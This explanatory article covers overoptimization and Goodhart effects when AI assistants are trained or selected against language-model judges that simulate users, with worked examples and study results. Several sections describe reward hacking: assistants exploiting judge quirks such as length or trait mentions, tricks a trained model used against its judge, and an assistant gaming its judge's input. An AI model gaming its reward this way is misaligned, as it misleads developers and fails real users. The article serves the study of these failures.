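# Goodhart effects when AI assistants are optimized against a simulated user judge

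## What a simulated user judge is and how assistants are optimized against one

A simulated user judge is a language model that scores an AI assistant's replies the way one particular user would. Developers use such judges to train assistants and to pick the best of several candidate replies. The judge usually works from a persona, a short text that describes the user's traits, tastes and history, such as "you are Maria, a nurse who likes short answers and gardening". Given that persona, Maria's question and the assistant's reply, the judge returns a simulated score from 0 to 10. A round of training might raise the average simulated score of the assistant's replies to Maria from 6 to 8.

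The developer wants to satisfy an actual nurse called Maria, where satisfaction means what she reports or which version she picks when she uses the assistant. The simulated score is a proxy for that. The persona is eleven words long, and the language model fills in everything else about Maria from its training on other people's text. An assistant optimized hard enough against the judge can therefore keep scoring higher with the simulated Maria after it has stopped getting better for the real one.

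### Writing the user's turns and scoring the replies

A language model can stand in for a user in two ways. It can write the user's side of the conversation, which makes it a simulated user, or it can score the assistant's replies. Papers on "user simulation" often don't distinguish these two roles, and many simulate the user only to write the messages. They leave the scoring to a rubric judge, a language model that applies general criteria without playing any particular person.

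Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used separate models to simulate the user and to judge the assistant. One model wrote the user's messages, working from a goal that the researchers had extracted from a real conversation in WildChat, a public collection of chats between people and chatbots. After at most five exchanges, two other models each scored the whole conversation with an integer from 0 to 10, and the average became the assistant's reward. The judges had access to the user's goal and the assistant did not, so they could check whether the assistant had worked out what the user wanted. In one variant, the researchers gave the simulated user a persona ("Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers"), which changed the user's messages but not the scoring method. A paper can therefore use persona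 conditioning without using a simulated user judge.

Sometimes one model both simulates the user and grades the assistant. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, trained agents for coding and web research on deliberately vague requests. The simulated user held the precise version of the request and answered the agent's questions from it. The same simulator then sorted each question by the effort a person would need to answer it. The agent received a small bonus (0.05) if every question was easy and a penalty of 0.1 or 0.5 for each harder one. A second grade measured whether the agent had respected the user's stated preference about how to interact. The simulator judged 14 of the 20 preferences the researchers wrote against a rubric, and simple rules, such as a count of the questions asked, checked the other six. The total reward combined both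 grades with a reward for getting the task right, which did not depend on the simulated user's opinion.

Writing user turns and scoring replies go wrong in different ways. If the simulated user turns are unrealistic, the assistant trains on conversations that real people do not have. Suh and colleagues note that chat models told to act as users write overly cooperative, tidy messages, whereas real users rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Poor scoring rewards the wrong replies even when the conversation is realistic.

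Evidence about how well a simulator writes user turns does not automatically apply to how well it scores answers, or vice versa. A simulator could write convincing messages as Maria and still be bad at predicting which of two answers she would prefer. Suh and colleagues held the judges fixed and varied only the simulated user, so their experiment is informative about turn-writing but provides almost no evidence about scoring. *MIMESIS* (2026) is limited in the same way. It introduced a simulator trained on human conversations and on 13 patterns of realistic behaviour. Agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 in the user's role, under all nine user models that the researchers held back for testing. This is encouraging evidence about turn-writing, though the nine test users were themselves models.

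### Reinforcement learning and best-of-n

Once there is a score, a developer can push it up in two main ways.

Reinforcement learning changes the assistant itself, called the policy in the technical literature. For each of many messages, the assistant produces several replies, the judge scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suh and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO gives each reply in a group answering the same prompt an "advantage", which is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how far a single update can move the model.

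Suppose eight replies to Maria score 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.2, so the best reply gets an advantage of about 1.6. Now suppose seven replies score 7 and the eighth scores 8, perhaps only because it mentions tomatoes. The spread is much smaller, so the tomato reply gets an advantage of about 2.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, with this method, advantages grow when the scores in a group lie close together. With a simulated judge, a slight and possibly spurious difference in score can therefore affect training more than a large, well-founded one.

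Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method related to GRPO, compares a reply's score with a baseline, an estimate of how well the assistant normally does. A second model, the critic, produces this estimate and is typically as large as the assistant. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes GRPO as removing the critic and estimating the baseline from the group's own scores.

Best-of-n doesn't change the assistant's parameters. The assistant drafts n replies for each one it sends, the judge scores them all, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares this method with reinforcement learning and describes it as a search very close to the starting assistant, because that assistant could already have written every candidate. Each step of reinforcement learning builds on the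 last, so it can move much further from the starting assistant. Both methods favor replies that the judge scores highly. If the judge rewards a feature more or less than the real user does, both will find replies that exploit the difference.

### Why developers simulate, and how RLPA does it

Feedback from real people would avoid much of the problem, but there is too little of it. Gao and colleagues note that human preference labels are expensive and that researchers need many of them to estimate preferences accurately. Suh and colleagues add that simulated conversations are cheap to scale and spare real users from half-trained models. Feedback from any one person is especially scarce. A user may rate three replies in a month, and the developer has no feedback from her when she first signs up. Training against simulated users has therefore become an established line of work. The survey *Bridging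 the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders the methods from those that simulate cooperative users with a clear task to those that simulate vague, emotional and persona-driven users. Along the same progression, rewards develop from a single success signal into dedicated scoring models.

*Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui et al., 2025) describes a complete example, reinforcement learning for personalized alignment (RLPA). It trains a small assistant, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, using 3,821 user profiles that list details such as age, occupation, interests, personality and location. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, plays the user. It is instructed to be cool and brief at first, to reveal no more than 15% of the profile in any message, and to object when the assistant flatters or repeats itself. Conversations can run for ten rounds, so a single pass through the profiles can require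 tens of thousands of scores, more than a panel of volunteers could provide.

At every turn the assistant writes down its current guess at the user's profile and then a reply. Each part earns its own reward.

The Profile Reward measures how well the assistant's guess matches the hidden profile. It equals twice the number of matching items, divided by the number of items guessed plus the number of items in the true profile. If Maria's profile has ten items and the assistant guesses five, four of them correctly, the reward is 8/15, or 0.53. Adding five wrong items to the guess lowers the reward to 8/20, or 0.40, which discourages wild guessing. A language model does the matching because two descriptions can mean the same thing in different words. Still, the guess is compared with a known right answer, the profile that the researchers supplied.

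The Response Reward has no such anchor, and here RLPA uses a simulated user judge in the full sense. A prompt tells GPT-4o-mini that it is a user of Weibo, the Chinese social network, whom a stranger has just added as a friend. Given a profile, the chat so far and the stranger's latest reply, the model decides whether to continue the conversation. It outputs 1 if the reply is natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative, and 0 if the reply fails on any of these. Zhao and colleagues describe the profile as the one the assistant has inferred, which would mean that the assistant writes part of its judge's input. The Profile Reward would then also keep that input tied to the hidden user. PPO trains the assistant on the sum of the two rewards.

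One worked example in the judge's instructions shows how specific its standard is. A food blogger mentions that a soufflé went wrong, and the reply explains the usual causes, including underbeaten egg whites and rough mixing. The English version of the prompt gives this reply a 0 for being formal and reading like an instructional article. Some food bloggers would agree with that score, but others would want the explanation.

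Zhao and colleagues tested the trained assistant on 74 new profiles, with the larger GPT-4o as judge, and it scored 73 out of 100 on average, up from 8 for the original small model. But the paper's appendix gives the same prompt for this test as for the Response Reward, so the assistant was judged on the criteria it had trained on, only by a larger model from the same company. At the first turn, when the simulated user had said only "Hello", the trained assistant already scored 62, against 14 for GPT-4o prompted to critique and revise its own replies. The assistant knew nothing about the user at that point, so the gap probably arose because it had learned the chatty register that the prompt asks for. Real Weibo users may well enjoy that register too, but none of them tried the trained assistant. Human annotators checked only the simulated user and the reward models.

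### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The general worry predates language models. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target the growth of the money supply, which they could hope to manage, in order to control inflation. Each bank chose the measure of money that had until then tracked national income most steadily. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he proposed a law that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management" as the first to refer to the law.

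Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper theory, but it caught on. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper on audit in British universities, *'Improving ratings'*.

The simulated score is a proxy for Maria's satisfaction, roughly as money growth was for inflation. The parallel is imperfect because Goodhart's explanation depends on incentives. People change their behaviour to meet a target, and the authorities who set it are tempted to show that they have met it. A training procedure has no motives and keeps whatever raises the score. Goodhart's point about the authorities still applies, because a developer has an incentive to report a higher simulated score as progress.

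Gao and colleagues brought the law into the study of language models under the name overoptimization, which means optimizing a proxy so far that the real target stops improving or gets worse. The real target can improve at first. Early in training, the assistant might stop padding its answers, and both the judge and the real Maria would rate it higher. Later it might cut a warning about a drug interaction to save a line, and mention roses in every answer. The judge's score could still rise from 8 to 9 while Maria went back to the older version.

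To judge when optimization has gone too far, researchers need to measure how much has taken place. They usually use KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which measures how far the optimized assistant's outputs have moved from the starting assistant's. It is the average, over the optimized assistant's replies, of the logarithm of how probable each reply is now divided by how probable it was at the start. If nothing has changed, the result is zero. It becomes large when the assistant regularly produces replies that it would once have produced one time in a thousand. For best-of-n, the divergence can be calculated from n alone, while in reinforcement learning it grows as training continues. KL divergence doesn't show the direction in which the outputs have moved. Gao and colleagues caution that an assistant can drift a long way without any change in its score, and that a small, well-aimed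 change can alter its behaviour substantially.

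## Why the simulated score and real satisfaction come apart: the theory

Whether optimization helps Maria depends on which replies the judge scores wrongly. Errors on replies the assistant almost never writes do no harm at first, but they start to matter when optimization makes those replies common.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization breaks the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They describe four mechanisms (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), which often operate together.

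Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. In the simplest model, the simulated score is the true value plus a random error, so a reply with a very high score is probably good but probably also overrated. Suppose that, across the assistant's draft replies to Maria, the judge's errors vary as much as real quality does, and both are normally distributed. A reply that scores two points above average is then, on average, one point better. Selecting high-scoring replies still helps her, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as apparently the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian statistics gives the right discount. The discount corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which reply ranks first.

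In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the observed range, but optimization pushes past that range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Maria's persona mentions that she likes short answers. Among the starting assistant's replies, say 80 to 400 words long, the shorter ones do please her more. If the judge keeps rewarding cuts below 80 words, training can end with six-word replies that omit the dose she asked about. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimization increases.

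Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. An assistant that has read Maria's history carefully will tend to answer well and also to mention her garden. The judge may learn to reward the mention, and training then makes the assistant mention the garden in every reply without making the replies more careful. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a scoring model can learn to reward length, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

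*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar case. Researchers trained a model to write human-like dialogue, with a small Qwen model as the judge. The trained model produced overlong replies, repeated affirmations and needless clarifying questions, and sometimes put several alternative lines in parentheses. The researchers added filters and a length-based reward, which stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All of them worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge not used in training. The training judge used a rubric and had no persona, but a persona would not obviously prevent the same tricks.

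Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. With a simulated user judge, the other agent could be a garden shop that fills its web pages with phrases the judge rewards, so that replies quoting the shop score higher. It could also be the assistant, since Gao and colleagues use the term for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. In RLPA, the judge apparently receives the assistant's inferred user profile, so an assistant could gain by inferring a user who is easy to please, though this would somewhat lower its Profile Reward.

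The mechanism affects which fixes a developer can use. Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces random noise, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the scores share, such as higher ratings for responses with garden references.

### Three replies and a judge quirk

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple example in which an assistant can answer a message in three ways. The judge's score gives 60% weight to true value and 40% to a spurious feature, which is a quirk in the sense used here. Reply 3 has a true value of 0.4 and a spurious feature value of 1.0, so it scores 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.64.

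| | Starting probability | True value | Spurious feature | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Reply 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Reply 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reply 3 is the worst of the three but scores slightly higher than the other two. The starting assistant rarely produces it, so the judge looks good at first, with a correlation of 0.88 between judge score and true value across the assistant's replies.

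Gans works out what reinforcement learning does here, but the arithmetic is easier for best-of-n. Best-of-n picks reply 3 whenever it appears among the n drafts, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It picks reply 2 only if all n drafts are reply 2, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise it picks reply 1.

With n = 4, the probabilities are 0.8647 for reply 1, 0.0576 for reply 2 and 0.0776 for reply 3. The average true value is therefore 0.8647 × 0.9 + 0.0576 × 0.6 + 0.0776 × 0.4 = 0.844. The average judge score, calculated the same way, is 0.613. The method is the same for other values of n.

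| n | Reply 1 wins | Reply 2 wins | Reply 3 wins | True value | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.762 | 0.626 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.537 | 0.635 |

Up to n = 4, selection mainly replaces reply 2 with reply 1, which benefits the user. After that, almost no reply 2 is left, and selection replaces reply 1 with reply 3. True value peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 the user would be better off with no selection. The judge's score rises throughout, gaining 0.022 between n = 4 and n = 64 while true value falls by 0.307. A developer who watched only the score would see slow, steady progress.

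Reinforcement learning with a weak enough penalty has the same result. Gans shows that as the penalty shrinks, the trained assistant gives reply 3 almost every time, and true value falls to 0.4. The spurious 40% causes this drop. He proves that the same training never makes the user worse off when the judge's score equals true value.

A judge can also mislead without any spurious feature. Suppose the judge rates warmth, brevity and thoroughness accurately and weights them as Maria's persona suggests, but Maria cares almost entirely about thoroughness when she is on a night shift. If the reply the judge rates highest isn't the one she would prefer, strong enough optimization will still produce the judge's choice. Gans proves that a system would do better if it kept the full range of replies and chose among them once it knew her weights. The proof assumes that the system learns her weights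 exactly, so it overstates how well such a system would do in practice.

### How much gentle optimization gains

True value rises before it falls in Gans's example. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) derives a formula for the early part of such a curve and uses it with a small set of human ratings to forecast gains.

The theory starts from a standard result about training that maximizes the average judge score minus a penalty proportional to KL divergence from the starting model. This objective is highest when each reply's starting probability is multiplied by e^(t × score) and the results are rescaled to add up to one. The number t is the strength of optimization, and a weaker penalty means a larger t. At t = 0, the probabilities don't change. At t = 6.7, the three replies in Gans's example go from 0.49, 0.49 and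 0.02 to about 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03.

For small t, this reweighting raises average true value by approximately t times the covariance between true value and judge score. KL divergence, which Choi and colleagues write as d, grows more slowly at first. It is zero at the starting assistant and cannot go lower, so a small first step costs almost nothing, and d is approximately ½σ²t², where σ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores. Solving for t gives √(2d)/σ. Putting that into the expression for the gain, and keeping one more term of the expansion, yields the law:

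gain in true value ≈ A√d + Bd

A = √2 × Cov(J, r) / σ

B = E[(J − mean J) × Z²] − ⅔ × E[(J − mean J) × Z] × E[Z³]

J is a reply's true value, r is its judge score, E is the average over the starting assistant's replies, and Z is the judge score minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation σ.

A is the product of √2, the correlation between the judge's scores and true value, and the standard deviation of true value, so it is large when the judge is accurate and the replies differ a lot in quality. B measures how the gain curve bends. Its first term is negative when replies with unusually high or low scores are worse than average. Its second term corrects for skewed scores, which change how much KL divergence a given amount of reweighting produces. If A is positive and B is negative, the gains begin to flatten.

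The correlation between a judge's scores and true value, together with the spread in true value, determines A but not B. Suppose Maria would rate six equally likely replies 0, 4, 6, 8, 8 and 10. One judge scores them 4, 5, 4, 5, 6 and 6, in the same order, and a second judge scores them 4, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 5. Each judge's scores have a correlation of exactly 0.75 with Maria's ratings, so A is 3.46 for both, but B is 0 for the first judge and −1 for the second. At d = 0.1 the law gives gains of about 1.1 points for the first judge and 1.0 for the second. Unlimited optimization raises Maria's average rating from 6 to 9 with the first judge, but only to 8 with the second.

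The law covers only gentle optimization. Choi and colleagues tested it mainly up to a KL divergence (d) of 0.10, and they state that it does not describe strong optimization. Best-of-2 is already outside that range, since its KL divergence with continuous scores is ln 2 − ½, or about 0.19. In Gans's example, A is 0.194 and B is −0.008. At d = 0.1, the law predicts a gain of 0.061, and the exact gain is 0.059. At d of about 0.6, where reweighting brings true value to its peak, the law predicts 0.145 and the exact gain is 0.119. When the assistant always gives reply 3, d is 3.9 and the law predicts a gain of 0.35, but true value has fallen by 0.34. The law misses this fall because A and B are averages over the starting assistant's replies, and reply 3 makes up only 2% of those, so it has very little influence on either.

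Choi and colleagues also prove an exact result for any strength of reweighting. True value keeps rising as long as its covariance with the judge's score is positive among the replies that the optimized assistant now writes. The covariance among the starting assistant's replies only determines whether true value rises at first. In the three-reply case, the covariance is clearly positive at the start, reaches zero when true value peaks, and is negative from then on. A judge that agreed with real users about last month's assistant can therefore disagree with them about this month's, even if neither the judge nor the users have changed.

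### Errors that build up over a conversation

So far the judge has scored single replies. In a conversation, the simulated user also writes messages, and an unrealistic message early on affects every message after it. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much damage this can do.

For each turn, let δ be the gap between the messages a real user might send next and those the simulated user might send. To compute it, take the difference between the two probabilities of each possible message, ignore the sign, and add up the differences. The result lies between 0 and 2, and a δ of 0.1 means that 5% of the probability sits on different messages. Wang and colleagues average this gap over the conversations that real users would have with the assistant. If H is the number of turns and R is the largest reward possible in one turn,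 their Theorem 3.2 states:

|total reward with real users − total reward with simulated users| ≤ R × (H × δ₀ + (H − 1) × δ₁ + … + 1 × δ_(H−1))

The proof tracks how far real and simulated conversations have drifted apart. The drift after any turn is at most the drift before it plus that turn's δ. An error in a user message therefore counts in that turn and every later one, so an error in the first message counts in all H turns.

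In a five-turn conversation with a reward between 0 and 1 per turn and δ = 0.1 throughout, the weights add up to 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15, so the simulated and real totals can differ by at most 1.5 out of a possible 5. An assistant that earns 4.0 with simulated users is therefore guaranteed at least 2.5 with real ones. With ten turns, the weights add up to 55 and the limit is 5.5 out of 10. With twenty turns, the limit is 21, which exceeds the maximum total of 20 and so guarantees nothing. These are worst cases, and the actual gap may be far smaller.

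The theorem applies to one fixed assistant, and δ depends on the assistant. Training can steer conversations toward situations where the simulated user is least realistic, which is extremal Goodhart in the user's turns. In one example, *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents against a simulated user at two settings of temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is. At the low setting, the agent kept earning high training reward while its real competence declined. The agent trained with the more varied user stayed competent.

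A second limitation matters more for simulated user judges. The theorem uses the same reward for real and simulated conversations, so it assumes that the reward is right and covers errors in what the simulated user writes, but not errors in the judge's scoring. Wang and colleagues give the example of a simulated user who cheerfully accepts a flawed document edit that a real person would send back. Their theorem covers the effect of that message on later turns, but it has no term for the mistake if the judge then gives the edit 9 out of 10. To include that mistake, a developer would have to add the judge's error for every turn. An error of up to 0.2 per turn could total 1.0 over the five-turn conversation, even if the simulated user imitated the real user's messages perfectly.

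Wang and colleagues' experiments test only the case that the theorem covers, because they reward the final document or answer by comparing it with a known correct one. In document editing, training against a prompted simulator lowered a small model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the reference text, from 32.2 to 26.1. Training against a fine-tuned simulator raised it to 34.6. This supports the idea that unrealistic user turns do harm, but no real people took part. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the user messages that the fine-tuned simulator learned from and also played the user in the final test.

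### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Regressional Goodhart only shrinks the gain when errors follow a normal distribution, but other distributions can be much worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. Normal errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

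In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) apply this to the KL penalty, which developers use to keep a trained assistant close to its starting point. They call an error heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that with such an error, some assistants earn an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

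Suppose the chance that the judge overrates a reply by more than x points is 1/x³. Overratings above 100 points then occur once in a million replies. An assistant that produces them once in a hundred replies gains at least about one point in average score, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Overratings above 1,000 points occur once in a billion replies, and producing them once in a thousand gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.013. For overratings above 10,000 points, produced once in ten thousand replies, the divergence falls to 0.002. Now suppose the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), which is a light tail. The first two strategies then require divergences of about 0.94 and 0.99, and aiming for even larger overratings doesn't reduce the divergence.

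If the judge's error is heavy-tailed, the assistant can earn a huge average score by writing one bizarre reply in ten thousand. Its other replies are unchanged, so Maria is no better off than before training, and the penalty barely increases. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit. The same difference between heavy and light tails appears when a developer keeps only replies that score above some threshold, so it is not specific to KL divergence.

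To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which learn to score replies from judgments of which are better. The scores looked approximately normally distributed in most tests, and one test on random text was ambiguous. The researchers also searched for text that one of the models would overrate. An assistant that used the best result of this search 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in score, at a KL divergence of 13.35. They did not search all possible text, and neither model was a chat model playing a user.

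A simpler argument applies to a judge that scores from 0 to 10. A score with a maximum cannot have a heavy tail, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. If almost all of an assistant's replies score 6, about a quarter must score 10 to raise the average to 7. If one reply in a thousand scored 10 at the start, the change is a KL divergence of about 1.2, which is large enough for a penalty to have a clear effect. But because of the maximum, a reply that stops Maria from making a dangerous medication error and one that is merely delightful may both get a 10, so the score does not favor the first.

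Ordinary overoptimization can still happen when scores are bounded. In Gans's example, all the judge's scores lie between 0.48 and 0.64, but true value still collapses because the judge overrates the worst reply. The judge's error depends on true value, which violates the reassuring theorem's independence assumption. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence is the most likely reason true quality falls in Gao and colleagues' fitted overoptimization curves, even though reward models appear to have light tails.

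Even if a judge's error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, it can limit how much selection improves satisfaction. Kwa and colleagues describe a judge that scores very good and very bad replies exactly but makes large random errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling replies with large positive errors, so satisfaction cannot rise past the top of the middling range, no matter how strict the selection is.

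In these bounded cases, a KL penalty limits the damage if the developer sets it correctly. In the three-reply example, the best setting stops reinforcement learning at a KL divergence of about 0.6, where true value is 0.86. A weaker penalty raises the judge's score but leaves the user worse off. The developer can't identify the best setting from the judge's scores, so they have to use real users' ratings.

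## Tests of a fixed judge: agreement with real people and best-of-n selection

Before optimizing anything, a developer can compare the judge's ratings of a set of replies with real people's ratings of the same replies. The comparison reveals quirks that an optimizer could exploit. If each prompt has several replies, it also shows how much one round of best-of-n selection would improve the replies. The test takes far less compute than a training run because the assistant's parameters never change.

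### Quirks that people don't share

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) splits personalization into three steps: inferring a user's traits from past conversations, picking the traits that matter for a new question, and writing a reply that uses them. The researchers took real users from WildChat and paid three annotators to check each step.

The inferred traits were already unreliable. The annotators found an additional 22% of them problematic when they came from real conversations instead of synthetic ones. More than half of the doubtful traits were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone "is learning French" from a single translation request. A judge given that trait would wrongly score replies as if the user were a language student.

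For the second step, the annotators and five language models decided whether a trait should affect the reply in 3,969 pairings of a trait with a question. Each annotator said yes about 20% of the time, and the models said yes 40–60% of the time. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.426 between annotators, 0.597 between models, and only 0.300 between a model and an annotator. A developer who checked one judge against another instead of against people would therefore see higher agreement, and combining such judges would not remove the errors they share.

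For a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, the small model Qwen3-4B labeled the trait "creative" relevant, with the explanation that the answer could connect to creative processes. After the researchers trained it on the annotators' majority votes, its explanation was that a creative person needs the same definition as anyone else. The annotators agreed with 27% of its "relevant" labels before training and 61% after.

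In the third step, each of the five models wrote a personalized reply using only traits that most annotators considered relevant. The annotators compared it with a generic reply without knowing which was which. Scores ran from 1 (strong preference for the generic reply) to 5 (strong preference for the personalized one), with 3 as neutral. The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than the generic ones. When the models judged the replies, all five rated the personalized ones more favorably than the annotators had.

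| Judge | Traits it called relevant that people did too | Average rating of personalized replies | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 27.2% | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.2% | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.4% | 3.52 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.5% | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.5% | 3.41 | 0.111 |
| Human annotators | | 3.18 | |

Zhang and colleagues write that the proprietary judges (Claude and GPT) agreed best with people, but Llama, whose weights are public, has the highest correlation in their own figures. Llama also gave the highest ratings by a wide margin. A judge can give higher ratings than the others and still correlate best with people, because the correlation compares rank orders, and adding half a point to every rating doesn't change the order.

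A bias that favors some replies over others does more damage. Zhang and colleagues found that people rated replies that named one of the user's traits ("Given your interest in machine learning...") only 0.03 higher than replies that didn't. Several of the open-weight judges rated replies that named a trait clearly higher. GPT-5.4 was close to people, rating them 0.07 lower. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 lower, so selection with Claude as judge would tend to remove mentions of Maria's garden even where she would have liked them.

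Models that named traits more often in their own replies also rewarded this more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This rests on five models, though only 5 of the 120 ways of ordering five models would match that closely or better. If the pattern holds more widely, using the same model as assistant and judge is a particular problem, because the assistant already writes many of the replies that the judge overrates. Suppose the bonus for mentioning Maria's garden is large enough to decide which draft wins. If one draft in ten mentions it, best-of-4 selection sends her a reply about the garden 34% of the time, compared with 94% if half of them do.

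Judges also rate an assistant's manner too generously. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to act as airline and retail customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. The participants chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2 and then filled in a survey about it. The researchers compared 31 language models with these people, both as customers and as raters of the agent.

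Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-5.1's ratings in detail because its agreement with people was about average. On a three-option question about whether the agent felt human-like (no, partially, yes), GPT-5.1's ratings were on average 1.11 points higher than people's, which is more than half the scale. On a five-option question about using the agent again, they were 0.83 points higher. Its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, by 0.15 points. Zhou and colleagues report that other models generally show similar patterns.

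The participants were role-playing, and a person who has actually missed a flight might rate the agent differently. The researchers also used GPT-5 to screen the sessions, partly on whether the survey answers fit the conversation. This could have removed some people whose ratings differed from what a language model would predict, in which case the true gap is larger.

This leniency misleads a developer who takes the score as evidence that customers will come back. It can also distort best-of-n selection, but only if the judge is more lenient toward some replies than others. The survey can't show whether it is, because every participant dealt with the same agent, and the study did not test whether GPT-5.1 would rank two agents as people do.

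The same data support the earlier point that writing a user's messages and scoring replies are separate skills. Among the 16 simulators for which Zhou and colleagues give detailed results, Claude 3 Haiku's survey answers were the closest to people's, at 78.3 out of 100 (groups of people agreed with each other at 97.4). But its messages were the least like people's in communication style, which covers things like message length and politeness.

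An automatic check used in place of the judge can also disagree with people. τ-bench marks a task as passed or failed by comparing the final state of the company's database with the expected one. People considered 70.6% of the failed conversations successful and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful.

### Predicting one particular user

The annotators in the WildChat study rated replies on behalf of strangers. Their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325 on average, which limits how well any judge could have done. If each rating is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a fourth annotator's ratings would correlate at about 0.44 with the average of the other three, so Llama's 0.376 is not much worse than another human stranger's result would be. That is little evidence of whether Llama could predict what the WildChat user would have chosen.

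In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) tested how well judges could predict which of two replies a person had preferred. Their data came from 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two unnamed models, and 723 participants in PRISM, an international study of people's conversations with chatbots.

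With no information about the user, Llama models of three sizes picked the reply the user preferred 54–57% of the time on Chatbot Arena and 52–54% on PRISM. Guessing would give 50% on both. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by keeping only pairs of replies on which five language model judges disagreed, so the Llama models would do better on a random sample of choices.

Personas alone did not help the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, predict users' choices. With personas that a language model had written from each user's earlier choices, its accuracy was 53.7% on Chatbot Arena and 53.8% on PRISM, compared with 56.7% and 54.4% without a persona. Examples of the user's earlier choices, selected for how well they helped predict others, raised accuracy to 62.0% and 57.8%. On Chatbot Arena, each additional example added about 0.8 percentage points. Personas did help the smaller models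 when the 70B model supplied the instructions for writing them. The full method, which combined such personas with examples, raised the 8B model's accuracy from 53.7% to 61.6%.

The personas may have contributed so little because much of their content would have fit almost anyone. PRISM participants had written a sentence or two on what they most wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether a given persona and statement came from the same person. It judged that 56.1% of the 70B model's personas matched the correct statement, and that 46–47% matched a random participant's statement.

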